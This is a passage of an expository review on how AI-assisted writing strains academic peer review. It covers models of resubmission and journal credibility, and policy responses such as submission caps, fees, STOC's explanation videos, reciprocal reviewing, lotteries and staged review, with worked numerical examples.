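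Most of the resulting reviewing goes to papers just above the real standard. If quality across all papers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a paper exactly at the real standard needs 14 attempts on average, a paper one standard deviation above it needs 3.2, and a paper two above needs 1.4. Papers within half a standard deviation above it make up 38% of the distinct papers submitted, but 64% of all submissions, counting resubmissions. The average paper is submitted 5.7 times. In each round the conference rejects 82% of submissions, and it later accepts all of those papers.

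Zhang and colleagues point out that reviewers at such a conference would feel that nearly everything they read is borderline. Ratings at ICLR have bunched around the acceptance threshold in recent years, and resubmitted papers could be part of the reason, along with writing and reviewer habits.

Zhang and colleagues warn that accepting these papers the first time would probably not reduce reviewing, because a lower bar also lowers the real standard and attracts weaker papers, which are then resubmitted repeatedly. The conference can save much reviewing only by moving the bar to a level of quality where there are few papers, and it then either loses some good papers or accepts some bad ones.

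Reviewers have more work when authors are more patient. If each round of waiting reduces the value of publishing to authors by 15% instead of 30%, the gap grows to 1.80 and the average paper is submitted 9.7 times instead of 5.7. The conference still publishes the same papers, so the extra reviewing doesn't benefit readers.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated authors who are unsure of their papers' quality and learn from reviews. These authors screen their own papers less well, which made the trade-off between the conference's quality and its review load significantly worse. This version is closer to real conferences. If every ICLR submission were good enough to be accepted somewhere eventually, most of the rejected ones should have reappeared by now, but most have not.

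### Several journals, one pool of reviewers

An author whose paper is rejected by one journal can usually submit it to another. Bergstrom and Gross extend their model from one elite journal to several identical ones that together have the same number of places. An author can try each journal once and incurs the submission cost c every time. The journals don't know which papers others have rejected. Each rejection lowers the author's estimate of the paper's chances, and the author stops submitting when the estimated chance of acceptance at the next journal falls below c/v.

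In their numerical example, adding journals improved the published papers but gave reviewers more work. Rejected papers return to the pile and lower each submission's chance of acceptance, so the least hopeful authors no longer submit, which improves self-screening. But those who do submit try several times, and this adds more reviews than the drop in first attempts removes. The effect is larger when reviews are noisy, because authors learn little from a noisy rejection and have less reason to stop.

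In the extreme case, authors know exactly how good their manuscripts are and have an unlimited number of journals to try. If the journals have room for a fifth of all manuscripts, only the best fifth are submitted, and each is resubmitted until a journal accepts it. Peer review then no longer selects papers and only deters other authors, by rejecting so often that they find it pointless to submit.

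In the earlier worked example, with a reward five times the submission cost, perfectly informed authors sent 44% of manuscripts to the single journal, and its papers averaged 1.15 in quality. With unlimited journals, the average is 1.40, the best possible. Each published paper takes 3.0 attempts, so reviewers see 59 submissions for every 100 manuscripts. Halving the submission cost would have lowered the quality of published papers at the single journal. With many journals and well-informed authors, it harms only reviewers. Readers get exactly the same papers, but each takes 5.2 attempts, and reviewers see 105 submissions for every 100 manuscripts.

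Sharing reviewers also adds to the load, because it leads each journal to desk-reject too few papers. Bergstrom and Gross's model ranks reviewers by how much a journal gains from following their verdicts. The gain is negative for a reviewer so unreliable that the journal would do better to reject the paper unread. A journal with its own reviewers uses them in order until the gain reaches zero, then desk-rejects its remaining papers. When several journals share reviewers, each request goes to a random reviewer among those in use, so a journal that sends out more papers brings worse reviewers into the shared pool but bears only part of the loss.

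Suppose the gain from a review falls evenly from 10 for the best reviewer to −10 for the worst. A single journal sends out half of its papers. Three journals that share a list of reviewers send out 75%, and nine send out 90%. Compared with a single journal, the total benefit from reviewing is a quarter lower with three journals and almost two thirds lower with nine. As the number of journals grows, the benefit approaches zero, because the journals keep asking reviewers until the average review is no better than a desk rejection.

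### When a rejected paper can be reworked in hours

In the Bergstrom and Gross model, authors stop resubmitting a paper because resubmitting takes effort and each rejection discourages them. Both deterrents weaken when a language model can rework a paper in an afternoon.

Authors who took a rejected paper to a new journal traditionally had to reformat it, rewrite the introduction for different readers and deal with at least some of the reviewers' objections. AI rewriting removes most of that work, so the main drawback of resubmitting is the wait for a decision. Zhang and colleagues already assumed this, so their model may describe authors with AI better than it described authors in 2022. The wait may also matter less, because someone with ten papers under review probably minds a delay to one of them less than someone whose year depends on a single paper.

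How soon rejections discourage an author also depends on how much work each submission takes. Suppose an author thinks a paper is equally likely to be strong, with a 50% chance of acceptance at each journal, or weak, with a 10% chance. The author's estimate of the paper's chance at the next journal is 30% at first, 24% after one rejection and 19% after two. An author who submits only when the chance is at least 20% will stop after two rejections. If easier rewriting lowers that threshold to 10%, the author never stops, because even a weak paper has a 10% chance. Noisier reviews have the same effect even if submitting takes as much work as before. If a strong paper's chance is 40% and a weak one's is 20%, an author with a 20% threshold never stops either.

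Resubmitting a rejected paper is often sensible. *Position* (2025), which argues for a conference track for refutations, describes a paper that won a best-paper award at ICLR 2025 after NeurIPS 2024 had rejected it. Its senior author said that the key contributions had not changed significantly. Authors know of cases like this, but a few famous ones don't show how often they happen.

The models assume that a paper's quality stays the same from one submission to the next, but AI could help authors improve it in between. If reviewers asked for a missing experiment, an author can now have an agent run it before submitting to another journal. But authors can also change the wording without fixing the problem. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) followed ICLR papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns, and interviewed some of the authors. Substantial revisions did not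 necessarily change the direction of the research. Authors made concessions while the reviewers could still affect the decision. After a rejection, those reviewers had no influence, and the next ones might not notice the same issue. The study covers only ethical concerns, but the same could easily happen with a weak control group.

Some authors also fear that reviewers will judge a paper more harshly if they know another venue rejected it. In a survey reported in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), 28.4% of authors said they sometimes avoid conferences that publish rejected submissions with their reviews, and more than half of those who explained why mentioned this fear. AI doesn't remove the risk, but a thoroughly rewritten paper with a new title is harder to recognize, and most journals don't publish their rejections.

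### What became of Organization Science's rejections

The only traced example of where heavily AI-written papers go after rejection comes from *Organization Science*. Gartenberg and colleagues searched journals, preprint servers and conference proceedings for manuscripts the journal had rejected since 2021. They could not find the vast majority, probably because many are still under review elsewhere.

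Of the 412 rejected papers whose abstracts scored above 70% for AI text, 1.9% had appeared in some journal, compared with 0.8% of the 4,180 that scored under 15%. None of the high-scoring papers had reached a selective journal, while some of the others had appeared in the best journals in the field. Papers scoring from 15% to 70% had done worse than the low-scoring group.

The percentages correspond to about 8 papers against 33. If every rejected paper were equally likely to appear elsewhere, a gap at least this large would arise about 3% of the time, and if the search had found only six of the eight, the gap would be unremarkable. Timing makes the result somewhat stronger, because all of the heavily AI-written rejections date from after ChatGPT's release, while roughly 1,850 of the low-scoring ones are older and have had longer to appear elsewhere. But 329 of the 412 heavily AI-written papers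 were desk rejections, so their authors could submit them elsewhere while other authors were still waiting for reviews.

These authors may be moving straight to journals that accept more papers, so the result doesn't show that AI text helps a paper get published. Zhang and colleagues' model includes such an outlet, the safe venue, but omits the reviewer fatigue and loss of reputation that real journals can face when they take in other journals' rejections.

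### How a journal could lose its credibility suddenly

An acceptance is useful to an author only as long as readers think the journal mostly accepts good work. Bichler and Gopal define a journal's credibility as the share of genuine contributions among the papers it accepts. The rest are worthless papers, flawed or trivial, that reviewers let through by mistake. In their model, researchers with genuine papers choose between the journal and an outlet that runs only automated checks. They weigh the value of an acceptance, which falls as credibility falls, against the wait for one.

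When a journal accepts worthless papers, its acceptances are worth less, and some researchers with genuine papers submit elsewhere. The share of accepted papers that are genuine then falls further, which drives away more of these researchers. Whether the decline levels off or keeps going depends on how many worthless papers arrive.

Their numerical example, scaled to 1,000 authors with genuine papers, has a journal that can handle 1,500 papers per period. All the worthless papers are correct but trivial, and reviewers accept them as often as genuine ones.

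| Worthless papers received | Genuine papers received | Genuine share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 970 | 91% |
| 400 | 730 | 65% |
| About 680 | About 290 | 30% |
| Slightly more | 0 | 0% |

The decline is gradual at first because one author's departure barely changes the value of an acceptance when most accepted papers are genuine. Once worthless papers outnumber genuine ones, each departure lowers that value more. Beyond about 680 worthless papers, the remaining genuine authors can't keep the journal credible at any level, and the last 290 leave together.

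An editor watching the queue would get no warning of the collapse. By the model's formula, authors wait 30% less just before it than when 400 worthless papers arrive, because so many genuine authors have already left.

A journal below the tipping point can also collapse if a scandal or other shock drives away enough authors for a while. With 100 worthless papers, the journal recovers as long as about 11 genuine papers still arrive, and with 400 it needs about 65. After a collapse, cutting the number of worthless papers isn't enough to bring the journal back, because no author wants to be the first to return to a journal that nobody trusts.

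The example makes the harsh assumption that reviewers can't tell trivial papers from genuine ones. The better they can, the more worthless papers a journal can receive before it tips. If they never accept any, the trap disappears and only the delays remain. Reviewers may also learn to distrust polish when polished but trivial papers become common, so that more submissions of this kind don't lead to more acceptances. Bichler and Gopal show that the tipping result can fail in that case. They also give an example in which easier production raises the number of worthless papers from 100 to at most 200, and the journal never tips. Their tipping result establishes that a collapse is possible and would be abrupt, but not that any real journal is close to one.

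Another of their results points the other way. Readers may judge a journal by the substance of its genuine papers as well as by how many of its papers are genuine. If its reviewers reward polish beyond a certain point, its acceptances are worth less to authors, and it reaches its tipping point with fewer worthless papers than the count of genuine papers alone would suggest.

Evidence of tipping would have to come from what a journal accepts and who submits to it. An audit of accepted papers could estimate the share that is worthless, and there are early signs that some get through. Journals have published hundreds of redundant studies based on the US health survey NHANES, and GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, announced that it had found 100 "hallucinations" in papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Even if each was in a different paper, those papers would make up under 2% of the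 program, and a false reference doesn't make a paper worthless. Neither count comes close to the shares in the table.

Total submissions are a poor measure of whether a journal is losing credibility, because worthless papers can replace genuine ones without changing the total. A researcher would have to check whether authors with a good record are leaving, and whether they leave faster as the share of worthless papers grows. The most distinctive sign would be established authors staying away even after a fee or a cap had driven out most of the worthless papers. Lost credibility would then be a likely cause, provided that the journal's reviewing capacity and those authors' alternatives had not changed in the meantime.

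*Organization Science* looks far from the point where its acceptances stop being trusted, since almost none of its published abstracts contain much AI text. The less selective journals that receive its rejections are at greater risk, and they are the least likely to have the staff or data to notice the problem.

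## What limits, fees and new review designs can restore

When a paper took months to write, the effort limited how many an author could submit and discouraged submissions that were unlikely to be accepted. It also showed that at least one person had worked through the argument, and it kept the number of papers roughly in line with the number of people able to review them. Language models have removed much of that effort, and venues are now trying to get the same results through rules.

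### Caps on submissions

The most common rule is a cap on how many papers one person may submit. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier, and they led to almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced that each submitter could post only two new papers a month from October 1, and called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Because arXiv doesn't select papers on quality, this cap protects moderators rather than reviewers. Several journals and conferences have also adopted caps, and Lawford lists most of them.

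| Where | Limit |
|---|---|
| *The Accounting Review* | 8 first-round submissions per author in any 24 months |
| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | Yearly budget per author, in which co-authored papers count for less |
| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory*, from January 2027 | 3 submissions per author a year, with at most 2 desk rejections |
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers per author |
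| CVPR 2027, a computer-vision conference | 25 papers per author |

Lawford models how a submission cap affects which papers authors submit, as well as how many. An author has M finished manuscripts and may submit only K of them. The author submits the best K, since submitting a weak paper means holding back a better one. If the manuscripts' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the submitted ones average 1 − (K + 1)/(2(M + 1)). With a cap of two, an author with three manuscripts submits papers averaging 0.63, and an author with ten submits papers averaging 0.86. Without a cap, the average would be 0.50 in both cases. In this model, extra manuscripts can't make a capped author's submissions worse, even if they are weak.

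This works even if authors don't know how their papers compare with other people's, as long as they can rank their own. The ICML authors' rankings predicted later citations, which suggests that many authors could rank their own papers before AI agents began doing research.

An author who left the experiments to an agent may not be able to tell which of their manuscripts are best. The normal distribution of quality that Bergstrom and Gross use can help estimate how much this matters. Suppose the cap is two, and all manuscripts come from a pool with mean quality 0 and standard deviation 1.

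| Error in the author's impressions (σX) | Average quality submitted, choosing from 3 manuscripts | Choosing from 10 manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect ranking) | 0.42 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| No idea | 0 | 0 |

An author who goes from three manuscripts to ten, and whose errors in judging them double from 1 to 2, still submits better papers than before (0.57 against 0.30). A cap therefore works even when authors judge their own manuscripts quite poorly, provided that the new manuscripts are as good as the old ones. If the new ones are much weaker and the author can't tell which they are, they can take places from better papers, and Lawford's guarantee fails.

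Submission caps also have to be low enough to matter. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that, by ICLR's own count, fewer than 0.2% of its authors had submitted more than 20 papers in the previous cycle. In the year ICLR introduced its cap, the number of papers it reviewed more than doubled.

They also simulated a much stricter rule for a conference like NeurIPS, a limit of two submissions per lead author. Reviewing took 24% less time, and the papers that authors held back were weaker on average than those they submitted. But the accepted papers didn't improve. The conference accepted 89% of the best 3% of papers written, compared with 91% without a cap, because prolific authors had held back some of their best work. Reviewers would have rejected most of the other held-back papers anyway. In the simulation, each review is as accurate as before,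 so the results don't include any benefit from spending the saved time on better reviews.

### Who gets round a cap, and who gets caught by it

arXiv's cap applies to the person who uploads the paper. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors do the submitting. Four co-authors who take turns could post 96 papers a year.

Conferences such as ICLR close that route by counting a paper against every author on it, but this can penalize people who have submitted very little. A doctoral student whose supervisor has already reached the limit can't submit a paper with the supervisor's name on it, even if it is the student's only one. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026) criticizes fixed caps for this reason, and because the members of a large team share responsibility for the reviewing their paper needs.

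Splitting each paper equally among its co-authors when counting submissions would be fairer to teams but easy to exploit. Suppose each author has a limit of two papers, and a paper with five authors counts as a fifth of a paper for each of them. An author who adds four nominal co-authors to every paper can then submit ten papers instead of two.

Shah wants the charge against an author's submission limit to fall as a paper gains authors, but no faster than the lead author's credit falls. He uses a model of credit that other researchers have checked against surveys, in which the lead author of a paper with a authors gets a share of 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/a), or 44% for five authors. With a limit of two single-author papers, splitting the charge equally among five authors lets the lead author submit ten padded papers, which earn 4.4 units of credit instead of 2. If the charge is also 44%, the lead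 author can submit only four such papers, which together earn 1.8. Shah proves that under this rule padding never gains an author more than one extra paper's worth of credit.

The result depends on the credit model. If a university counts every paper as one, regardless of coauthors, four padded papers earn more credit than two honest ones. This is a realistic worry, since business schools have responded to a ranking based on publication counts. Shah also describes more generous versions of the rule for organizers who want to favor teams, but acknowledges that padding becomes worthwhile again under them.

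Avasthi (2026), in a post organized with Claude's help, objects on behalf of productive researchers that arXiv's cap ties the pace of science to its moderators' spare time. A researcher using AI tools and laboratory automation may get from one question to the next in days, and this is still human science if people choose the questions and judge the results. Papers that arXiv rejects also count toward the cap of two.

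A cap on submissions is harder to justify at arXiv than at a journal. A journal with a fixed number of places has to turn papers away, while arXiv has no such limit, and nobody can read a paper there while it is held back. But moderators still have to look at each submission, and a cap of 24 papers a year would have affected very few people before AI. Lawford points out that caps don't limit the number of authors, and that an author who reaches one venue's limit can submit elsewhere.

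### Charging for submissions

A fee restores the cost of submitting more directly than a cap does. In the worked example of Bergstrom and Gross's model, halving that cost raised the share of authors who submit from 55% to 74%. A fee as burdensome to authors as the effort they no longer make would return the share to 55% and the average quality of accepted papers to its earlier level.

*California Management Review*, a business journal, introduced a submission fee on September 1, 2026, citing a sharp increase in manuscripts. According to Lawford, the journal had already tried caps and found them insufficient. Cotton (2013) found that editors who can use both fees and slow decisions to discourage weak papers screen best with a moderate amount of each. Lopez-Lira and Seyfi (2026) derive the best fee and reviewing capacity for a journal facing growth in AI-written submissions.

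The usual objection is that fees select for money. Lawford's comparison with caps makes this precise. Each author has ten manuscripts, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the journal wants to review two per author on average. It can cap submissions at two, or set a fee that brings the average down to two. Applying Lawford's formula to an invented community, where half of the authors are well funded, gives these results:

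| Rule | Papers submitted by each well-funded author | Papers submitted by each poorly funded author | Average value of papers reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of two | 2 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Fee that everyone feels equally | 2 on average | 2 on average | 0.90 |
| Fee that poorly funded authors feel 46% more | 3.5 on average | 0.5 on average | 0.84 |
| Fee that they feel 67% more | 4 on average | None | 0.80 |

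If the fee burdens everyone equally, it works better than the cap, because an author with five excellent manuscripts can submit all five and an author with none submits nothing. As the burden becomes more unequal, well-funded authors submit weaker papers and poorly funded authors hold back good ones. In this example, the cap works better once the fee burdens poorly funded authors about 36% more than the others, which is a small difference compared with the gap between a professor with a grant and a student paying out of pocket.

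The table assumes that both groups do equally good research. If stronger authors are less deterred by the fee, the fee gives them more of the reviewers' time and works better than the table shows. If many strong authors are poorly funded, it works worse. So the objection that fees favor authors with more money is decisive only where money and research quality are weakly related, and nobody has measured that relationship for journal submissions.

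AI makes the exclusion more likely because, as authors finish more manuscripts, the journal has to raise the fee to keep reviewers' workload the same. In one of Lawford's examples, the fee burdens half of the authors at least 50% more than the rest, and this half submits nothing once everyone has 12 manuscripts. This result assumes that manuscript values have an upper limit, because otherwise an author would sometimes have a manuscript worth submitting whatever the fee. The weaker conclusion that poorer authors submit much less doesn't depend on this assumption.

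Fees have two other problems. Overconfident authors, who were common in the NeurIPS survey, will pay a fee that should have deterred them. A cap avoids this problem because authors only have to rank their own papers. A fee at one journal may also send a paper to another, where someone else has to review it. Fourie concludes that fees reduce the total demand for reviewers only if some authors try fewer journals before giving up.

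### Papers that their authors can't explain

Caps and fees reduce the number of submissions, but neither shows whether an author understands the paper. The program committee of STOC, the theoretical computer science conference, is mainly concerned with that understanding. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It limits each author to five submissions, publishes the submissions with the authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

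Theorists have reason to worry about this even when a proof is correct. They read papers largely for ideas they can use elsewhere, and a proof nobody understands offers few. Authors who don't understand their own proof also can't tell a referee which step is new, or notice that the formal version proves something slightly different from the stated theorem, as happened with the matrix-multiplication preprint. The referee has to do that work. Before AI, an author could hardly write a proof of a new theorem without understanding it, so referees didn't need to ask whether the author understood the proof.

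The video also helps the cap work. A limit of five papers improves submissions only if authors can tell which five are best, and an author who can explain a result is more likely to know whether it matters. Someone who understands a paper can make a short video about it in little time. Someone who doesn't can still read out a script written by a model, so a video is weaker evidence of understanding than answering unexpected questions, which the authors at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* failed to do. But an editor has to be present to ask those questions, and can't do that for hundreds of papers.

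Publishing submissions under their authors' names puts reputations at stake. This probably deters some people, as the survey of machine-learning authors about published rejections suggested, but it may equally deter a careful author with a risky idea.

These rules did not keep the number of submissions down. The conference's public list showed 1,665 in November 2026, against about 800 at each of the two previous editions. There would presumably have been more without the rules, but nobody knows how many. The list also doesn't show whether the added papers are weak. AI has helped theorists prove real results this year, and a video requirement isn't meant to keep those out. Over the next few months, the committee can observe whether the videos help referees reject papers faster, which would be a better test of the rules than the total.

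### Papers that bring their own reviewers

Other rules require submitters to review papers too, so that the supply of reviews grows with the number of submissions.

ICLR and CVPR now apply a mild limit on submissions. CVPR's *2027 Author Guidelines* allow each author at most one paper that has no eligible reciprocal reviewer among its authors. An eligible reviewer is someone with an accepted paper at one of a list of venues. ICLR 2027 has a similar rule. About a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no such reviewer among their authors.

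ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) is much stricter. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the main computational linguistics conferences, received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. From October, every submission must name a qualified person who will review or oversee papers, and one person can support at most two submissions. Submissions that don't meet this requirement enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity, and the organizers desk-reject those not drawn. Authors may nominate someone outside the team, who must vouch that the paper is ready for a leading conference. People who repeatedly endorse poor work risk having their accounts banned.

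ACL Rolling Review refused newcomers' request for one free submission each, because most of the people behind the unsupported papers had submitted only one. ICLR's version of the rule would therefore have done little there, since a limit per person can't curb a surge in submissions that comes mostly from people who each send one paper.

In their simulation, Arbuzov and colleagues found that such rules save little and fall mainly on new authors.

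| | No limit | ICLR's rule | No submission without a past acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers blocked | 0% | 3.6% | 10% |
| Reviewing time saved | 0% | About 4% | 10% |
| Best 3% of papers accepted | 91% | 89% | 84% |
| Share of blocked papers led by the newest authors | None blocked | 76% | 68% |

The newest authors made up only about 29% of the simulated community. The blocked papers were about as good as the others, because past acceptances also came from noisy reviews. Authors with a past acceptance were, on average, only about a tenth of a standard deviation better than those without one.

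That last finding assumes that newcomers are as able as everyone else and that nobody submits low-effort papers. ACL Rolling Review reports outright spam among its submissions, and if much of it comes from people without a publication record, the record is a better way to tell authors apart than the simulation allows. The simulation also measures hours saved, while the organizers' immediate problem was finding enough reviewers. A reciprocal rule should help with that more than the 4% figure suggests, though the new reviewers may do little. Someone who reviews only in order to submit has more reason than a volunteer to paste in an AI-written report.

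### Lotteries before review

ACL Rolling Review uses its lottery to ration places among unsupported papers. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026) studies a lottery that authors choose to join. Those who join accept, say, a 10% chance that the venue will reject their paper at random before anyone reads it. Reviewers have fewer papers to read, so they judge the rest more accurately.

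In their model, the best outcome is for authors with weak papers to join the scheme and those with strong papers to stay out. The venue then saves reviewing time on papers that it would probably have rejected anyway. An author who joins slightly lowers the chance of getting that paper published, and benefits only because the venue selects better from everyone's papers. The scheme therefore depends on how much authors care about the literature they read compared with their own publications. Voluntary participation achieves more than 80% of the possible gain when authors put nine tenths of the weight on the literature, but almost none when they put only a tenth on it.

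The lottery's benefit depends on how quickly reviews improve when the load falls. In the model, the standard deviation of reviewers' errors is proportional to the share of papers under review, raised to the power β. Most of the main results use β = 8. With that value, removing a tenth of the papers cuts the size of reviewers' errors by 57%, which is hard to believe. If a venue has a fixed number of reviewing hours, as in the earlier worked example, β is 0.5 and the cut is 5%.

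When everyone submits and the journal accepts a fifth of all papers, the accepted papers have an average quality of 0.99. If every author joins a lottery that removes a tenth of the papers, the average rises to 1.23 with β = 8, falls to 0.97 with β = 0.5, and stays the same at a β of about 0.9. Under fixed hours, a lottery for everyone therefore saves work but makes the accepted papers slightly worse, and quality improves only if weak papers enter the lottery and strong ones stay out.

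They probably would not, because authors with weak papers would have to know that their papers are weak, and the NeurIPS survey suggests that few do. The people who submit many AI-drafted papers to build a publication record are also the least likely to put the literature first. Tang, Handfield and Garcia offer the lottery as a thought experiment about cooperation, not as a policy, and it is more useful as one. An editor who picks papers to review at random reduces the reviewing load but does not separate weak papers from strong ones.

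### Changing how reviewers spend their time

The measures so far change who submits or how many papers arrive. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that conferences should change how they judge papers instead, since three full reviews of every paper put about three quarters of the reviewing time into papers that the conference rejects. They propose three stages, here for 1,000 submissions:

1. An AI system reads each paper and turns back the 200 that are least ready, for unclear writing or basic errors of reasoning. It does not judge the idea. A conference that won't let an AI reject papers can skip this stage.
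2. The AI system drafts a short summary of each remaining paper, covering the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence, and the authors correct it. Each submission names one of its authors as a reader. Readers put ten randomly chosen summaries in order from best to worst, which takes about an hour, and twenty readers see each summary.
3. The 300 papers that rank highest get three full reviews each, to check whether the paper delivers what its summary claims. The conference accepts 245 on the basis of the rankings and reviews together.

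This takes 3.4 hours of expert time per submission, compared with 6 for three full reviews at two hours each. The same team's ICLR study applied it to the 40,458 papers at ICLR 2027, allowing three hours for a full review. Sorting then takes 1.6 hours per submission and full reviews take 2.7, for a total of 87 working years of 2,000 hours. The first round of ICLR's actual reviews took about 188 working years. The 87-year total excludes the half hour that authors spend correcting each summary, which would add about 8 years.

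In simulations with ICLR 2027's level of review noise, the staged version also accepts more of the best papers, taking 76% of the top quarter compared with 53% under ICLR's own rating scale and number of reviews. The team also tested how the design performs at NeurIPS's level of noise when the sorting works less well than they assumed.

| | Three full reviews | Staged review | Staged, with sorting three times as noisy | Staged, with errors that readers share |
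|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers ranked in the top 3–10% that are accepted | 74% | 96% | 86% | 82% |
| Accepted papers that fresh readers would accept again | 51% | 73% | 60% | 57% |

The gain comes from averaging. Twenty independent judgments cancel out far more error than three, so their average can be better even if each is much worse than a full review. The main assumption is that a reader learns as much about a paper's quality from six minutes with a summary as from two hours with the paper. That can't be right, but the third column of figures shows that the assumption can be quite wrong without removing the advantage.

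Shared errors are more worrying, because adding readers doesn't average them away. All twenty read the same summary, and if it makes a trivial result sound important, they will all rank it too high. The test in the last column divides the disagreement measured at NeurIPS, where reviewers had the whole paper, so it may understate how much error readers of a summary share. Arbuzov and colleagues also tested a bias toward polish, but assumed that the fixed format removes it from summaries.

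Fabricated results are a particular danger because they can make a paper's summary look excellent. The third stage is the only one likely to catch them, and it has 300 papers for 245 places. If reviewers find serious flaws in more than 55, the conference can't fill its program without returning to papers it had already rejected. Expert reviewers with access to the code reported integrity problems in 28% of the agent-written FARS papers. At that rate, 84 of the 300 papers would have them. A real conference would receive a much better mix of papers, but the design leaves little margin if the mix gets worse.

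Another weakness is that readers gain by ranking competitors low. There are known ways to prevent this, such as having people rank only papers from outside their own group, but the simulations don't include strategic behavior. Authors whose papers drop out before the third stage also get no written review, only the AI system's report and the paper's approximate rank. For a newcomer, missing the review may be a bigger loss than missing the acceptance.

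Arbuzov and colleagues point to experience at ALMA, a large radio observatory in Chile, where each applicant for telescope time ranks ten proposals by other applicants. Across five application rounds and more than 8,000 proposals, applicants' rankings followed the same broad patterns as those of expert panels. Applicants also disagreed with one another about as much as panel members did before discussion. But ALMA began hiding applicants' and reviewers' names when it switched to this system, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having applicants do the ranking. Telescope proposals are also short and describe work that nobody has done yet, so a reader loses less by seeing only a few pages than they would with a finished paper.

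A conference could test the sorting without changing any decisions. Authors would sort summaries of 1,000 papers already in ordinary review, and the conference would compare the resulting rankings with the reviewers' scores and a second committee's scores. At twenty readers per paper, that is 2,000 one-hour sorts, or one person's working year, which is about half a percent of the time spent on ICLR 2027's first round.
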